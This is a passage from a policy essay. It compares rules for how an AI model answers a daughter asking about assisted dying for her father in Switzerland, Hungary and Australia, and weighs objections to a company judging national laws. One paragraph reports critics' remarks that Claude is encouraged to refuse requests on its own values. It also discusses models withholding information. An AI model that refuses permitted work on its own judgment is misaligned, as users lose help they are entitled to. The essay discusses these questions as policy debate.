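| One answer everywhere | Says his wish is acceptable and explains Swiss law | Says the same and explains that Hungary forbids assistance | Says the same and describes the state scheme in full |
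| Obey local law only | Explains his options, with no rule for the moral question | Explains the ban and avoids anything a court might call assistance | Withholds whatever the federal law might cover |
| Mirror local opinion | Approves if most Swiss people do | Approves if most Hungarians do, even though the law forbids it | Approves if most Australians do |
| Describe the disagreement | Gives the main arguments and Swiss law | Gives the same arguments and Hungarian law | Gives the same arguments and Australian law |
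| Conditional deference | Answers fully, since no law restricts the information | Explains both Hungarian and Swiss law, but won't arrange the journey and says why | Explains who qualifies and how to apply, omits instructions on the drugs and says so |

Mirroring public opinion gives the least useful answers. The daughter hasn't asked what her neighbours think, and in Budapest, hearing that they approve could encourage her to do something she might go to prison for.

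The legal part of the answer has to differ under every rule because the laws differ, so "one answer everywhere" can apply only to the moral verdict and to how much the model tells her. The model's verdict might comfort her in Budapest, but the developer would be taking a side, without any mandate from Hungarians, on a question the Court left to Hungary.

Conditional deference takes more work to apply. Hungary's ban on assistance meets the first three conditions fairly well. It applies to everyone, it aims to protect people who might be pressured into dying, and Hungary's Constitutional Court examined the country's ban on euthanasia in 2003. To keep the restriction narrow, the model declines only tasks that help with the act, such as filling in an application to a Swiss organisation. It still tells her that Swiss law is different and warns her that she could face prosecution for taking him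 there. According to the Council of Europe handbook, personal autonomy includes the ability to make choices "without coercion", and she also needs accurate information to make such a choice.

Deliberation gives less reason to defer to the Australian law. Parliament passed it fourteen years before Victoria's scheme began, so it could not have considered how the two would work together. A developer should therefore read the law as narrowly as its words allow. Explaining who qualifies and which office to contact is very different from urging anyone to die. Instructions about lethal drugs are closer to the harm Parliament had in mind, and many developers would withhold them in every country.

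The fourth and fifth rules also work together, since one governs what the model says about the moral question and the other what it withholds. In all three cities, the model could set out the arguments fairly, explain the law, and mention palliative care, which her father may want whatever he decides. If the conversation suggested that either of them was in immediate danger of suicide, the model should address that first.

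### A company as judge of national laws

Conditional deference lets a private company decide whether a parliament deliberated properly or whether a law depends on prejudice. Nobody elected the company, it hears no evidence, and it earns money in the countries it judges. A Hungarian could reasonably ask why an American firm's staff should assess a law that her own Constitutional Court has examined. Conditional deference also seems to give the company more power than it would have if it always deferred.

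Critics of Claude's constitution have raised related worries. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review essay, notes that Anthropic encourages Claude to refuse requests when its values are at stake, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Mor and colleagues observe that when a state makes law, detailed rules give more power to the legislature and broad standards give more to judges. In an AI company, the same firm holds that power either way. According to an essay on the legal website Lawfare, developers cannot fully see how their own models reach decisions. A company might therefore adopt the five conditions sincerely and still not know whether its model applies them.

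The best reply is that a company cannot avoid judging laws. A company that obeys every law has decided that an order to hide a massacre deserves obedience. It also has to interpret vague laws, as the Australian example shows. Conditional deference does not let the company annul a law. The Hungarian ban still binds everyone in Hungary, and the state can still prosecute or block the company. The company decides only what its own product will do, and it has to decide that under the other rules too.

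This answers the charge that the company takes over the role of a court, but it does not show that the company will judge well. The company can improve its judgment by relying on public findings where they exist, such as those of national courts, the Strasbourg court and the Human Rights Committee, instead of asking its own staff to assess parliaments. It can also publish the reasons for each restriction and let users contest them before an independent reviewer. Shany notes that AI companies do not usually offer independent complaints mechanisms, and the Oversight Board's *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, an essay by someone who spent four years on the Board, calls for outside supervision.

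Outside review would not remove the company's financial interest. If a small country passes a bad law, the company can refuse to apply it and lose little revenue. If a country with a hundred million paying users passes the same law, the company's staff will be under pressure to find that parliament deliberated carefully. A reviewer could test for this by comparing how the company treated similar laws in large and small markets.
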